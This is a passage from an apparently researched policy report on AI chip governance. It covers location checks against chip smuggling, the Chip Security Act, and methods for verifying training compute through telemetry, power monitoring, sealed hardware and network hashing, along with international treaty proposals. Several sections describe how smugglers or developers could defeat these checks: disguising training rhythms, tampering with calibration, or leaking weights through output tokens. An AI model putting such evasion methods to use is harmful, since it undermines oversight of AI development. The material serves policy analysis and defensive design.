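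The report is more cautious about location checks than many of their supporters are. It concludes that the checks would help enforcement by producing leads and making smuggling more expensive, but that they have "significant shortcomings" that have received too little attention in the policy debate. Some controlled chips lack the secure hardware needed to sign a reply. Others may lose their connection, and a smuggler can exploit the rough location estimates by putting chips near a border. Feldgoise said that nobody can know how many smugglers the extra cost would deter. He thinks the realistic goal is to expose large smuggling rings, since no enforcement system will stop every shipment.

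Given these uncertainties, CSET would let each responsible company choose its own method at first, as long as the method met the four criteria. After a trial period, BIS could require one method or continue to allow several. Results from different methods would be hard to compare in the meantime, so BIS should at least specify how companies report them.

### What the checks would cost

Brass and Aarne estimated in 2024 that a software-based system would cost under $1 million to set up and run for several years. That now looks low for a worldwide system. IAPS estimated that the checks would need 100 to 500 new servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. CSET's range was 39 to 500 landmark servers, according to R Street Institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part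 2* (2026). At the same price per server, 39 would cost just under $1 million a year.

Renting existing servers might be cheaper. A demonstration on H100s used Google's cloud service for its landmarks, according to Transformer. None of these sums includes the staff needed to investigate each alarm, who could easily cost more than the servers. Without them, $12.5 million a year for a million chips is $12.50 per chip per year, while an H100 costs about $25,000. CSET calls the cost "feasible but non-trivial", which seems right for BIS's budget, though the cost is tiny compared with the value of the chips.

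### Where the chip's key is kept

A ping can be trusted only if the key that signs the reply is secure. If someone copies the key from an H100 in Shenzhen, a computer in Johor can answer in its place. According to R Street Institute's summary, CSET considered three places to run the signing process. Ordinary software is the cheapest but least secure, because the owner controls the machine it runs on. Dedicated hardware is the most secure, but it cannot help with chips already in use. CSET preferred firmware, the low-level software that operates the chip itself, because a manufacturer can add it to existing chips and an owner cannot easily change it.

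In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose identifying each chip by a hardware fingerprint instead of the key, because an owner with physical access and enough skill might extract the key. No two chips of the same type are physically identical, and a suitable test can detect the small differences between them. In small-scale tests, their prototype recognised chips it had measured before with up to 100 percent accuracy.

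That result does not show that the method would work for a million chips. If a wrong chip passed as the right one once in 10,000 comparisons, the tests would probably not reveal the error, but an owner with 10,000 spare chips could expect to find a substitute. A chip's behaviour may also change with heat and age. Fingerprints could still be a useful second check alongside the key, since a smuggler would have to defeat both.

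A speaker in Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* described an approach that does not measure distance, in which systems regularly confirm that their neighbours are still there. Taking one server would break the pattern, so a thief would have to move the whole group to keep it intact. This reveals less about the owner than a ping does, but it does not show where the group is. It would be much better at catching the theft of a few servers from a data centre than at catching the shell companies that send entire orders to China.

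### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

The nearest thing to a working system is Fleet Intelligence, a tool that Nvidia announced in December 2025 to help customers manage their chips. Customers install a small program (an agent) on their servers. It sends data on the chips' condition, energy use and location to Nvidia's cloud, where a dashboard shows the whole fleet, each site and each machine, according to TechSpot. For export compliance, the tool is used to assess whether chips are at an authorised location by combining these data with communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

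The tool supports Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and the newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. According to Nvidia, it offers attestation only on the newer two. An attestation is a chip's signed statement about its identity and state, which Nvidia's service compares with reference values for a genuine, unaltered chip. The eight H100s in Johor could therefore appear on the dashboard, but the service would not confirm cryptographically that they were the chips in the registry. This limit is more in the service than in the hardware, since H100s proved their identity to landmarks in the earlier demonstration.

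Fleet Intelligence monitors more than 100,000 GPUs, according to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026). Even if every one were 2.3 times as fast as an H100, they would provide only about 1 percent of the world's AI computing capacity. The number of monitored GPUs should grow, because Nvidia announced on 30 November 2026 that it would require "neoclouds" outside the United States to use the tool. Neoclouds are newer companies that specialise in renting out AI chips. Nvidia did not say when the requirement would start. It also said it would continue to visit customers' sites after delivery.

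The tool was designed as a management aid, which makes it weaker as a check on location. A customer who wants the dashboard has good reason to keep the agent running and report accurately, but a smuggler does not. Location data from an owner's software are no more reliable than the owner's word, and only the signed identity and the measured delay are hard to fake. Nvidia also collects the results itself, and it would lose sales if they looked bad. This is partly why CSET wants an independent operator to run the servers.

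### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would make such checks a legal duty rather than a company policy. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, and a bipartisan group of eight House members followed with their own version (Reuters, *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling*, 2025). The bill covers the export-control categories for advanced AI chips and the computers that contain them, and would require these products to have a "chip security mechanism" before export (CSIS, *The Architecture of AI Leadership*).

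The bill does not necessarily require pings, despite its reputation. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 defines a mechanism as software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure, and its examples include on-site audits. The Commerce Department would choose among the options, which Newsroom America describes as mainly inspections, company statements and location signals. Rehman points out that the March text extends several of the original bill's deadlines.

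| Duty | May 2025 bill | March 2026 text |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce requires a mechanism for exported chips | Within 180 days | Within one year |
| Commerce requires reports of possible diversion or tampering | Within 180 days | Within one year |
| Commerce finishes assessing stronger mechanisms | Within one year | Within two years |
| Commerce requires stronger mechanisms it finds appropriate | Mandatory | Optional, up to two years after the assessment |

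Under the March text, the stronger mechanisms might not be compulsory until four years after the law passed, long enough for Nvidia to sell several new generations of chips. Four years is the maximum, so the department could act sooner. It could probably order pings within months for chips that already have the necessary hardware, but an entirely new security feature has to wait for the next chip design.

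Rehman, a blogger who disclaims any legal expertise, also objects that the bill describes audits as "periodic". Owners could prepare for audits held on a fixed schedule, such as every June. But the bill doesn't forbid random visits, so the department could require them in its regulations. Rehman also wants the optional record of each chip's location and end user to be mandatory, because states could later use it to verify a treaty. A mandatory record would also provide an address to compare with the results of location checks.

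The March text also changes what exporters must report, which may matter more than the longer deadlines. The original bill required them to report credible evidence of diversion. The new text requires a report whenever a mechanism fails to confirm, after a reasonable time for repairs, that a chip has not gone to a forbidden destination. An exporter would therefore eventually have to tell BIS about a chip that stopped responding, which the original bill might never have required.

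The act has moved quickly since November. Tim Scott's approval was the last that congressional leaders needed to attach the three chip bills to the annual defence bill (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). On 8 December 2026 a senior House Republican released the text of the defence bill. It contains new requirements for businesses to track their chips, and the House could vote on it that week (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*). The final wording may differ from the March text, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so some form of chip tracking now seems likely to become law.

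### Whether the technology is ready

The chip industry has consistently disputed that tracking chips' locations is feasible. In July 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, and other trade groups asked Congress for a full review of technical feasibility before it imposed "burdensome" tracking. In March 2026 the association called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Hoefer (2025) similarly argued in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage* that the proposal was not yet viable and might do more harm than good.

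Bill Foster, an Illinois congressman and co-sponsor of the act, says Nvidia was much more confident in private. He told MIT Technology Review, in an interview that Newsroom America summarised, that Nvidia's representatives reacted during technical discussions with "yeah, of course we can do this". They never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Foster wants the bill to pass, which is a reason to treat his account with some caution. But he is a physicist who has designed chips, and independent experts interviewed by Reuters agreed with him that Nvidia's chips already contained much of the necessary technology.

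The two sides of the dispute over the 180-day deadline are partly discussing different tasks. Critics point out that major changes to a chip's architecture take two to three years. This is a good objection to requiring a new hardware feature by the deadline, but it is weak when the requirement is only for pings from chips that can already sign. James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute told Transformer that Nvidia's documentation shows the required key is already built into its processors. If so, checking an H100's rough location needs a firmware update and some landmark servers, which one IAPS estimate said could take as little as six months.

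Feasibility also depends on the manufacturer. A requirement that Nvidia can meet with an update might force a smaller company, whose chips have no protected key, to redesign its product. The association has to represent both companies. Letting the smaller company use inspections until its next generation of chips would solve most of the problem, and the March text appears to permit this.

Nvidia's decision to use Fleet Intelligence against smuggling has made the industry's broadest claim, that location checks are infeasible, hard to maintain, because Nvidia is now telling its own customers to adopt them. The checks remain untested against a well-funded smuggler who is trying to defeat them. AI Frontiers argues that even an imperfect system would be worth having, because an early sign of trouble lets BIS act faster and raises the smuggler's risk of being caught. This holds as long as officials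 treat a passed check as one piece of evidence. If they treat it as proof and cancel inspections, they could end up worse informed than before.

### Whether tracking weakens the chips

Mark Dalton of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, accepts that a tracking network is feasible but argues that it could damage cybersecurity. To prove a chip's identity, pings would rely on its trusted execution environment, a sealed-off part of the chip that protects customers' data even from the company running the machine. Dalton thinks that adding a path from this environment to the outside network would create a weakness in the component that customers trust most. He also worries that attackers could overload the landmarks with traffic or mislead them by manipulating delays.

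The first concern is serious because a mistake in a firmware update could affect every chip that receives it. But Dalton goes too far in claiming that the weakness would defeat the whole purpose of the protected environment. The environment already signs statements for remote computers so that customers can check that a rented machine is genuine. For a ping, the server could pass it a random number and send back the signature, without letting the landmark send commands or read data. The added risk then depends mainly on how much new code Nvidia writes and whether outside experts can test it.

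An attack on the landmarks would do limited damage if a failed check led only to a report. The chips would keep working, and the keeper would have a few days of bad data. IAPS also discusses a stronger measure, in which chips shut themselves down whenever they cannot confirm their location. Under that measure, an attacker could stop thousands of data centres by disabling a few hundred servers.

Other critics fear surveillance and compare the act to the Clipper Chip, an American encryption device of the 1990s with a built-in way for the government to read messages. The Center for AI Safety, which supports the act, replies that the location checks do not decrypt anything, and that companies would hold the location data and notify the authorities only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering. The first point is convincing, but the second fits the original bill better than the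 March text, under which BIS would also learn of chips that merely failed a check and could keep its own record of every exported chip's location.

The most pointed accusation came from China, where authorities questioned in the summer of 2025 whether Nvidia's chips contained backdoors, hidden ways around a product's security. Nvidia denied it and said there was "no such thing as a 'good' secret backdoor" (Taipei Times, 2025). Around the same time, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, confirmed that the government was discussing changes to chips for better location tracking, which did not help Nvidia persuade Beijing.

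A ping that the owner knows about gives nobody secret access or control, so it is not a backdoor. Buyers still have to trust that the firmware does only what Nvidia describes, and publishing the relevant code would help them check. The commercial worry is that some buyers will choose Huawei instead. Beijing has already told state-funded data centres to stop using foreign AI chips, so the sales at risk are mostly in places such as the Gulf and Southeast Asia. To win those sales, Huawei would have to supply enough chips of comparable quality.

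Foreign buyers will be harder to reassure if location checks become a step toward remote control. Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced GPU, and the licence would have to be verified before the chip could connect. Buyers could then reasonably fear that the US government might refuse the licence and leave them with a data centre of chips that do not run.

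## Checking what registered chips are used for

A correct registry shows who has enough chips to train a large model, but not whether they have trained one. A company with 32,000 registered H100s could use them for ninety days to train a model with 10²⁶ FLOP or to answer customers' questions with an existing model, and its registry entries would be the same. A government with rules about training therefore has to check what the chips are computing.

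### What a use check has to establish

A regulator may want to know how much computation went into a model, what kind of work the chips were doing, and whether the developer followed the rules for that work. These rules can be quite detailed. Shavit's examples include whether the training text contained code for cyberattacks, what share of the training steps used reinforcement learning, and how well the model performs on tests of particular abilities.

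Developers have good reasons to keep most of this evidence secret. A competitor that obtained the weights could run the model without paying to train it, and the data and training settings are trade secrets too. Many proposals therefore leave the files with the developer and give the verifier only hashes (cryptographic fingerprints), like the one a registry's keeper could publish each month.

According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a verifier has to check both that declared work is what the developer claims and that there is no undeclared work. The second check is harder because it means proving that something did not happen. One approach is to account for all the chip time. If a company has 10,000 H100s and its records account for the work of only 6,000 over ninety days, the other 4,000 could have performed 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP at 40 percent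 utilisation. That is enough to train a model above the European Union's threshold for safety evaluations.

### Shavit's procedure

The most fully described procedure is still Shavit's, from 2023. It has six steps:

1. At random moments, firmware briefly pauses a chip and copies the section of the model's weights in its memory to the owner's storage. It keeps a hash of the copy on the chip or sends a signed hash to a server that the verifier trusts.
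2. The developer keeps a transcript of each training run, with the settings, the data in the order the model processed them, and full copies of the weights at intervals (checkpoints). The verifier receives hashes of these files.
3. An inspector picks chips at random from the list of owners, reads the stored hashes and looks for signs of tampering.
4. The developer identifies the transcript that explains each snapshot and loads the real files into a cluster that both sides trust and that has no outside connection.
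5. The verifier repeats a few segments of the training there, starting from one checkpoint and processing the recorded data up to the next. The result should closely match the recorded weights.
6. Programs in the same cluster check the data, settings and finished model against the rules.

The snapshots have to be taken at random times because an owner who knew the schedule could load harmless weights just before each one. A snapshot is good evidence because it contains at least millions of numbers, and a different training history would be extremely unlikely to produce the same ones.

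An inspector needs to find only one chip that saved a snapshot during the illegal part of a run. Shavit assumes that each chip saves one every ten days on average, which gives it a 95 percent chance of saving at least one in a month. Suppose the legal limit is 10²⁵ FLOP, and an owner of 100,000 H100s trains a model with twice that much, using 3,800 of the chips for a month to do the second half. A randomly chosen chip then has a 3.6 percent chance of holding a snapshot from the second half (0.038 × 0.95), and inspecting about 63 chips that month gives a 90 percent chance of finding one. This works only for runs of about twice the limit, because a snapshot from the first half could have come from a legal run.

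Shavit estimated that inspectors would have to examine about 232,000 chips a year to catch a run of this size anywhere in the world. If each inspector examined 1,000 chips a year, this would take 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. He assumed a world stock equal to roughly 30 million H100s, so the estimate still covers today's 20 million.

All these numbers depend on a complete list of owners. If the list omits the 3,800 chips, the developer's transcripts will look perfect, because they will correctly account for everything on the declared chips.

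*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reviews eight proposals for international agreements and finds that they pay more attention to monitoring known chips than to finding hidden ones. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as dangerous training needs less hardware. Satellite images reliably reveal data centres above 10 megawatts, or about 10,000 H100-equivalents, but may miss smaller ones. Registered chips are easier to deal with because, if nobody can verify what they are doing, the agreement can require the owner to switch them off and let inspectors confirm that they stay off.

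### Checking a transcript by re-running it

Shavit left the fifth step partly unsolved. That step builds on proof of learning, a technique for showing that one trained a model by producing its training history. Researchers have found ways to forge histories that pass the original test. A developer hiding an illegal run is also more dangerous than the forgers the technique was meant to stop, because the developer knows the true history and may be willing to spend more on the forgery than on the training.

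Forgery would be harder if the developer had to generate the starting weights from a known random-number formula, so that it could not present one long run as several short ones. It would also be harder if the developer had to submit hashes of its data and settings before training began, when nobody could know which weights the chips would later save. Neither requirement would rule out forgery, and Shavit expected verifiers to keep some of their tests secret, as nuclear inspectors do.

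Even a correct re-run may not match the original bit for bit, as *Hawkeye* (2026) points out. Chips round their results as they calculate, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The verifier therefore has to tolerate small differences, and a dishonest developer can try to hide something within that tolerance.

Researchers have made good progress on this problem for inference, the running of a finished model. In *DiFR*, Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) compare each token (a word or piece of a word) that a provider's model produces with the one a trusted copy would have chosen from the same random seed. Their method detected models with weights compressed to 4 bits almost perfectly within 300 tokens. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) goes further by predicting the exact outputs of language models on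 four types of Nvidia chip, including the H100, which makes the check a simple pass or fail. This requires the provider to report the hardware and software conditions.

These results matter for training because an owner will probably say that much of its chip time went to inference for customers, and a verifier can now check a sample of that inference. Repeating segments of a training run across thousands of chips is harder, and the developer would have to store many checkpoints, each of which may take up terabytes.

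### Measurements from the chip itself

A check with less overhead uses readings that chips already produce. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) recorded nine of these readings once a second, including power, temperature and memory use, during 1,404 runs on nine types of Nvidia GPU. The readings reveal nothing about the model or its data. A classifier using them distinguished training from other work with 98.2 percent accuracy. Over five rounds, they then invented ways to disguise training and retrained the classifier to catch them. The classifier was between 43 and 87 percent accurate on the hardest disguises when it had not been trained on them.

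The classifier also mistook about 3 percent of other work for training. If a regulator ran it daily on 100,000 chips that were only serving customers, it would falsely flag about 3,000 of them each day. A cloud company could use such a tool to decide which tenants to question, but a 3 percent error rate is far too high for a formal accusation.

The readings also pass through software that the owner controls, so an owner could replay old readings while training something else. To prevent this, the chip would have to sign the readings with a protected key. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that the H100 already has counters for its operations and can sign statements about its state. But the counters were built for debugging. Large training runs also use thousands of GPUs, and according to a 2025 design study that Ansari cites, the chip's protected mode did not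 yet work for jobs on several GPUs.

*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) explores what a verifier can learn without trusting either the chip's firmware or the computer around it. Its timing and memory measurements can indicate that a chip is busy, which would help account for chip time, but they are much weaker evidence of what the chip is doing.

### Sealed enclosures

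*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a more ambitious design, usually shortened to FlexHEG. It puts the AI chip and its memory in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second, smaller chip called the guarantee processor, which can encrypt and sign the data that leave the enclosure. According to Ansari, the guarantee processor could also count operations and record hashes of the training data, and the device would erase its secret keys if someone broke the seal. A regulator could then get a signed answer about, for example, whether a training run exceeded 10²⁵ FLOP, without receiving the model.

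The guarantee processor could also enforce rules by stopping work that breaks them, but a verifier does not need that power, and many foreign buyers would object to it. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) keeps the processor and the enclosure separate, partly so that different parties can design and make them. This may help rivals trust the device, since neither would have to supply all of it.

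FlexHEG needs new equipment, so it would not cover most chips already in use. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) warns that a state could stockpile legal chips without the mechanism and train prohibited models on them. A registry would have to record which chips had the enclosure and keep tracking those that didn't.

### Power and network traffic

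A verifier can check what a chip is doing without trusting the chip by measuring its electricity supply. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 while it ran seventeen language models and twenty-five other workloads. From five-second recordings, their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy on models that were not in its training data. The clearest sign of training was a brief drop in current when the chip updated the model's weights. The current drops because this step depends more on memory speed than on calculation.

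Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded only the work that the operator had declared, then flagged anything that did not resemble it, so the verifier needed no examples of cheating. In tests on one H200, the monitor caught all 188 episodes of training that alternated with inference, usually within about three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. That is a good result for one chip, but at the same error rate, 100,000 chips would produce more than 11,000 false alarms an hour.

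The monitor's weak point is its original calibration recording. Kimpson found that adding ninety seconds of training to this 28-minute recording could make the monitor miss one kind of hidden training completely, without raising an alarm. Inspectors would therefore have to supervise the recording closely. The tests also used a model with only 168 million weights, so the results may not carry over to frontier models.

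Putting a probe on every chip would be expensive, but a building needs only a few power meters. In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate together, pause to exchange results and start again about once a second, so the building's power draw rises and falls in the same rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a detector that follows this rhythm even when it drifts. On simulated data, it found at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs from two power readings a second, with a 1 percent false-alarm rate.

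They also tried eight ways of hiding the rhythm. Only one worked well, which was to vary the amount of work in each step widely. The best version hid training in 73 percent of five-minute observations, but a full day of monitoring still caught 87 percent of the runs. It also made learning less efficient, so a small model in one experiment needed 93 percent more computation to get the same result. An owner could instead smooth the building's power draw with batteries. The verifier would then need a meter between the batteries and the chips.

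Power readings are better evidence of what kind of work a chip is doing than of how much. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) points out that the energy needed for one operation depends on the chip, its firmware and its cooling. A verifier who knows the total energy used can therefore only roughly estimate how much computation took place.

Network traffic provides a different kind of evidence. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes a device that hashes everything entering or leaving a data centre. The owner stores the traffic, and the verifier later asks for a random sample to be checked in a secure facility.

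This device would make it hard to get a secretly trained model out of the building, though it would not stop the training itself. The main remaining leak is through the answers sent to customers. Because a re-run may differ slightly from the original, an owner can hide about a tenth of a bit of information in each token. A fully used cluster of 200,000 GPUs, each producing 2,000 tokens a second, could leak 40 megabits a second this way, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Exact re-runs of inference would prevent most of this leakage.

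### Mixed work and reinforcement learning

Pure training is fairly easy to recognise because it repeats the same cycle for weeks. According to *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026), it keeps thousands of chips at or near full power for days or months, while the load from inference varies at random. Running training and inference together hides the cycle. *Workload composition smooths aggregate power demand while sustaining short-horizon ramps* (2026) models a data centre where training jobs use whatever chips are not serving customers, a sensible arrangement that also smooths the building's total power draw.

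The most effective disguises in the chip tests were also mixtures. Gargiulo and Kulp had the most trouble detecting a method that trains a small add-on to a model, instead of all its weights, and scatters the updates among ordinary inference. Their classifier caught it between 48 and 88 percent of the time, depending on the model. Adding a rule for the drop in current raised this to at least 98 percent. The disguises in their tests also slowed training by 28 to 69 percent, so a developer hiding a frontier run would need many more chips or much more time.

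Reinforcement learning routinely combines inference with weight updates. A model attempts many tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the developer updates the weights to make successful attempts more likely. Producing the attempts is inference, and the chips doing it will look much like chips serving customers. If this inference takes 80 percent of the chip time, a detector that recognises only the updates will miss four-fifths of the computation.

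The 2026 tests provide little evidence on how serious this problem is. Gargiulo and Kulp did not record any reinforcement learning, and Rahman and Tajdari do not include it in their list of training types. The building-level detector looks for chips working in step, so it might miss a run that generates attempts and updates weights at different times. Shavit also recognised that developers cannot submit hashes of their data in advance if the model produces the data during training.

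Re-running the work is probably the best answer. A developer could record a hash of each batch of attempts as the model produced it. The verifier could then use a method like DiFR to check that the recorded model produced those attempts, and could repeat some of the weight updates that followed. This would require more storage and more trusted computing capacity than checking an ordinary run. The rule would also have to specify whether the computation spent on attempts counts toward the limit.

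Alternatively, a government could require owners to declare all large workloads, so that it would not have to tell training from inference before checking a sample. Another reason to consider this, according to Ansari, is that a finished model can become more capable just by using more computation on each answer. But the government would then be inspecting customers' ordinary use of AI, a considerable intrusion for a rule about training.

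### Equipment that both sides can trust

A domestic regulator can choose its own meters and order companies to install them, but rival states have to worry about each other's equipment. A Chinese operator would suspect that an American network device was being used to steal its model weights, and American inspectors would suspect that a Chinese device was reporting false hashes.

*Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, proposes putting simple verification devices in each data centre to collect evidence. A separate data centre that both sides have checked would analyse the evidence without revealing the underlying data to either side. This separation is sensible because a device with one narrow job is much easier to examine than an H100, which has 80 billion transistors. It also limits the number of large computers that both sides have to trust.

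To check a device, both sides could read its published design and code, then compare a scan of the finished chip with the design. Baker and colleagues list this comparison as an unsolved research problem. Inspectors could also take apart a random sample of devices. Ansari thinks even a state could not secretly alter thousands of chips one by one. Ansari sees a greater danger in a hidden flaw introduced at the factory, which would affect every device in a production run.

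Cankaya and colleagues try to avoid the problem by not using any processor that both sides must trust. In their design, a passive splitter divides the light in the optical cable that carries the hashes, so the owner gets an exact copy of everything the verifier receives. Some parts of the network traffic need random numbers, which either side could use to send hidden messages, so each side commits to a number before seeing the other's, and the device combines the two. The design is promising, but nobody has built it yet. The researchers expect a demonstration to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

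### How soon the methods could work

Baker and colleagues group the options into six layers and say each could in principle verify compliance by itself. They think states should combine several, since a developer would then have to defeat all of them. The table compares the layers using their assessment, Ansari's estimates and the recent tests. The entries for intrusion and cost are judgements.

| Layer | Works on installed chips? | Intrusion | Confidence today | Main cost | Time to deploy |
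|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Some; older chips may need replacing | Low if chips sign only summaries | Low against a state that holds the chips | New chip designs | 5½ to 8 years for full metering |
| Network taps and FlexHEG | Simple taps yes; FlexHEG no | Medium | Largely untested | New devices, stored traffic | Months for a tap demonstration, years for FlexHEG |
| Power sensors with re-running | Yes | Medium | Good on single chips, simulated for buildings | Sensors and a trusted cluster | Sensors first; re-running needs research |
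| Whistleblower programmes | Yes | Low | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are | Rewards and protection | Now |
| Staff interviews | Yes | High for employees | Depends on how well people lie | Interviewers | Now |
| National intelligence | Yes | High | Unclear, and hard to prove to others | Varies | Now |

Baker and colleagues expect that developers could get around the three technical layers until research and infrastructure advance substantially. Harack and colleagues similarly find that states cannot verify rules on data-centre computing today, but could after five years of serious effort. Their estimate allows for some unfavourable conditions, including training across many small sites and secret military use of AI.

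Ansari rated 20 mechanisms in April 2026 and found that the ones most useful for a treaty were the least developed. Physical inspections and cloud companies' billing records are available now. Proof of training, FlexHEG and counters that reliably measure a chip's total operations still need research. For the counters, Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years of development, followed by four more years before enough chips have them. If work started now, enough chips would have counters some time between 2032 and 2034.

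Some of Ansari's other ratings are already out of date. The April review found no published false-alarm rates for detecting training from power use, and no systematic tests of classifiers on deliberately disguised workloads. The experiments published since June provide both, though only for simulated buildings and small numbers of chips. The obvious next test is to measure the power use of a real cluster whose operator is trying to hide a training run, preferably one that uses reinforcement learning.

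A domestic regulator could start with cloud companies' billing records, which show how many chips each customer used and for how long, without waiting for the harder methods. It could then ask for transcripts of the largest jobs. For example, a customer that rented 10,000 H100s for three months should be able to explain what it used them for.

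## Whether every state must take part

A government can demand training records and send inspectors only where it has authority, so chips in a state outside the registry escape the checks described so far. How much this matters depends on what the registry is for. A single state that stays out can defeat a worldwide limit on training, but officials looking for smuggled chips can do useful work even if most governments don't take part.

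### The argument for including everyone

Suppose forty states, including the United States and China, agree that nobody will train a model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. At 40 percent utilisation, about 3,250 H100s can do that much computation in ninety days. At $25,000 each they would cost roughly $81 million, which many governments outside the agreement could afford. Anyone who obtained the resulting weights could copy them, so the model might not stay in the state that trained it. Developers inside the agreement could also move their work there by renting the outsider's chips or opening a subsidiary. The states that kept to the limit would then give up the most capable models without getting the safety they wanted, and some would probably leave.

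Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute develop this argument into a full draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). They want to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until researchers know how to do it safely, which they think could take decades. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China paused together without restraining anyone else, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years.

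The argument for including every state rests on the view that a single superintelligence, built anywhere, could kill everyone. A government that holds this view cannot tolerate any outsider with enough chips to build one. But a government that mainly fears cyberattacks or mass unemployment might think a two-year delay well worth having, even if it expected some outsider to catch up eventually.

### The terms of the proposed agreement

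The draft sets different rules for training runs of different sizes.

| Computation used | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve the run in writing |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned, with possible exemptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
| Above 10²³ FLOP of further training on an older model | Banned |

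These limits are low enough that a company could not legally train DeepSeek-R1 again, a Chinese model released in January 2025 that took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher and colleagues chose a low ceiling because nobody can reliably predict which size of training run will produce a dangerous model, and because better algorithms let developers train more capable models with the same computation each year. They would therefore also restrict research on such algorithms.

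Under the proposal by Scher and colleagues, each member state would have 120 days to move every cluster above the 16-chip threshold into declared facilities and submit a register of the chips' locations, types and serial numbers. It would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips. The 120-day deadline looks too short even by the proposal's own estimates. In an appendix, Scher and colleagues expect authorities to register clusters of 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, clusters of 1,000 by day 10 and clusters of 100 by day 100. They don't expect the smallest covered clusters to be registered until the second year.

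The United States and China would initially be the only members of the governing council, and each could veto its decisions, including those on challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to suspected secret sites. Each could therefore block visits to its own sites. Both would still have their own intelligence services, which the other would promise not to obstruct, but a satellite image of a suspicious building reveals much less than an inspection inside it.

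Members would normally refuse to sell AI chips, or the equipment for making them, to a state that stayed out. That state could still rent monitored chips in member states, although members could end that too. If members had credible evidence that it was training a prohibited model, they could impose sanctions, sabotage the project with cyberattacks, seize the chips or, as a last resort, bomb the data centre. A member could leave only after a year's notice, during which it would have to surrender or disable its large clusters and chip-making equipment. After leaving, it would face the same threats as any outsider.

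The agreement could therefore work without every state's signature, as long as the threats made the others comply. The United States bombed Iraq in 1998 after it obstructed weapons inspectors, and Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in 2025. North Korea, which left the nuclear treaty and tested a bomb in 2006, faced sanctions and kept its weapons. These precedents suggest that a threat to bomb a data centre might deter a small state with a few thousand chips but would be much less believable against Russia or China. Scher and colleagues mention that the United States and China could put kill switches in each other's clusters, which would make leaving the agreement harder without requiring a military strike, but they left this out of the draft.

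The "pause button" proposal by Al Ramiah and colleagues would build more of the enforcement into the hardware. Besides a global registry and export controls, it includes production quotas, chips with built-in limits on computation, and licences that the chips would need to keep working. A limit built in at the factory would go with the chip to any country, including one that had refused to join. Cooperation from states with chip factories would then matter more than cooperation from states with data centres. However, older chips would not have the limit, and engineers in a country that hadn't joined would have a strong reason to try to remove it from newer ones. Al Ramiah and colleagues accept that not all of the hardware is ready to deploy.

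### The argument that a few states are enough

Most governments have too few AI chips to train a frontier model. Scher and Thiergart point out that export controls help keep these governments from getting enough, which reduces the number whose participation is crucial. They also concede that the United States might manage with domestic regulation alone, at least in the short term, if it kept its lead through strong export controls and stopped other states from stealing model weights.

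*America First*, an essay on slowing AI progress, starts from the claim that only one country can produce a frontier model and asks whether the United States could set the pace alone. It argues that the need for a global deal rests on the idea that China would otherwise overtake. Acting alone would avoid the hardest negotiation, but if Scher and colleagues are right that China is only about six months behind, the United States could slow down for only about that long before losing its lead. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) also warns against taking that lead for granted, because Chinese researchers have been very inventive with far less computing power.

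A registry covering both the United States and China is a less risky way to keep the number of members small. According to the latest figures from Epoch AI, published in October 2026, 72 percent of the AI compute supplied since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips China makes itself. The other 18 percent or so went to all other countries. The American share is growing, and reached 78 percent of new capacity in the first half of 2026, according to Yam News (2026). China has about 18 percent of the world's AI chips by number, but many of them are slower models, so its share of compute is much smaller.

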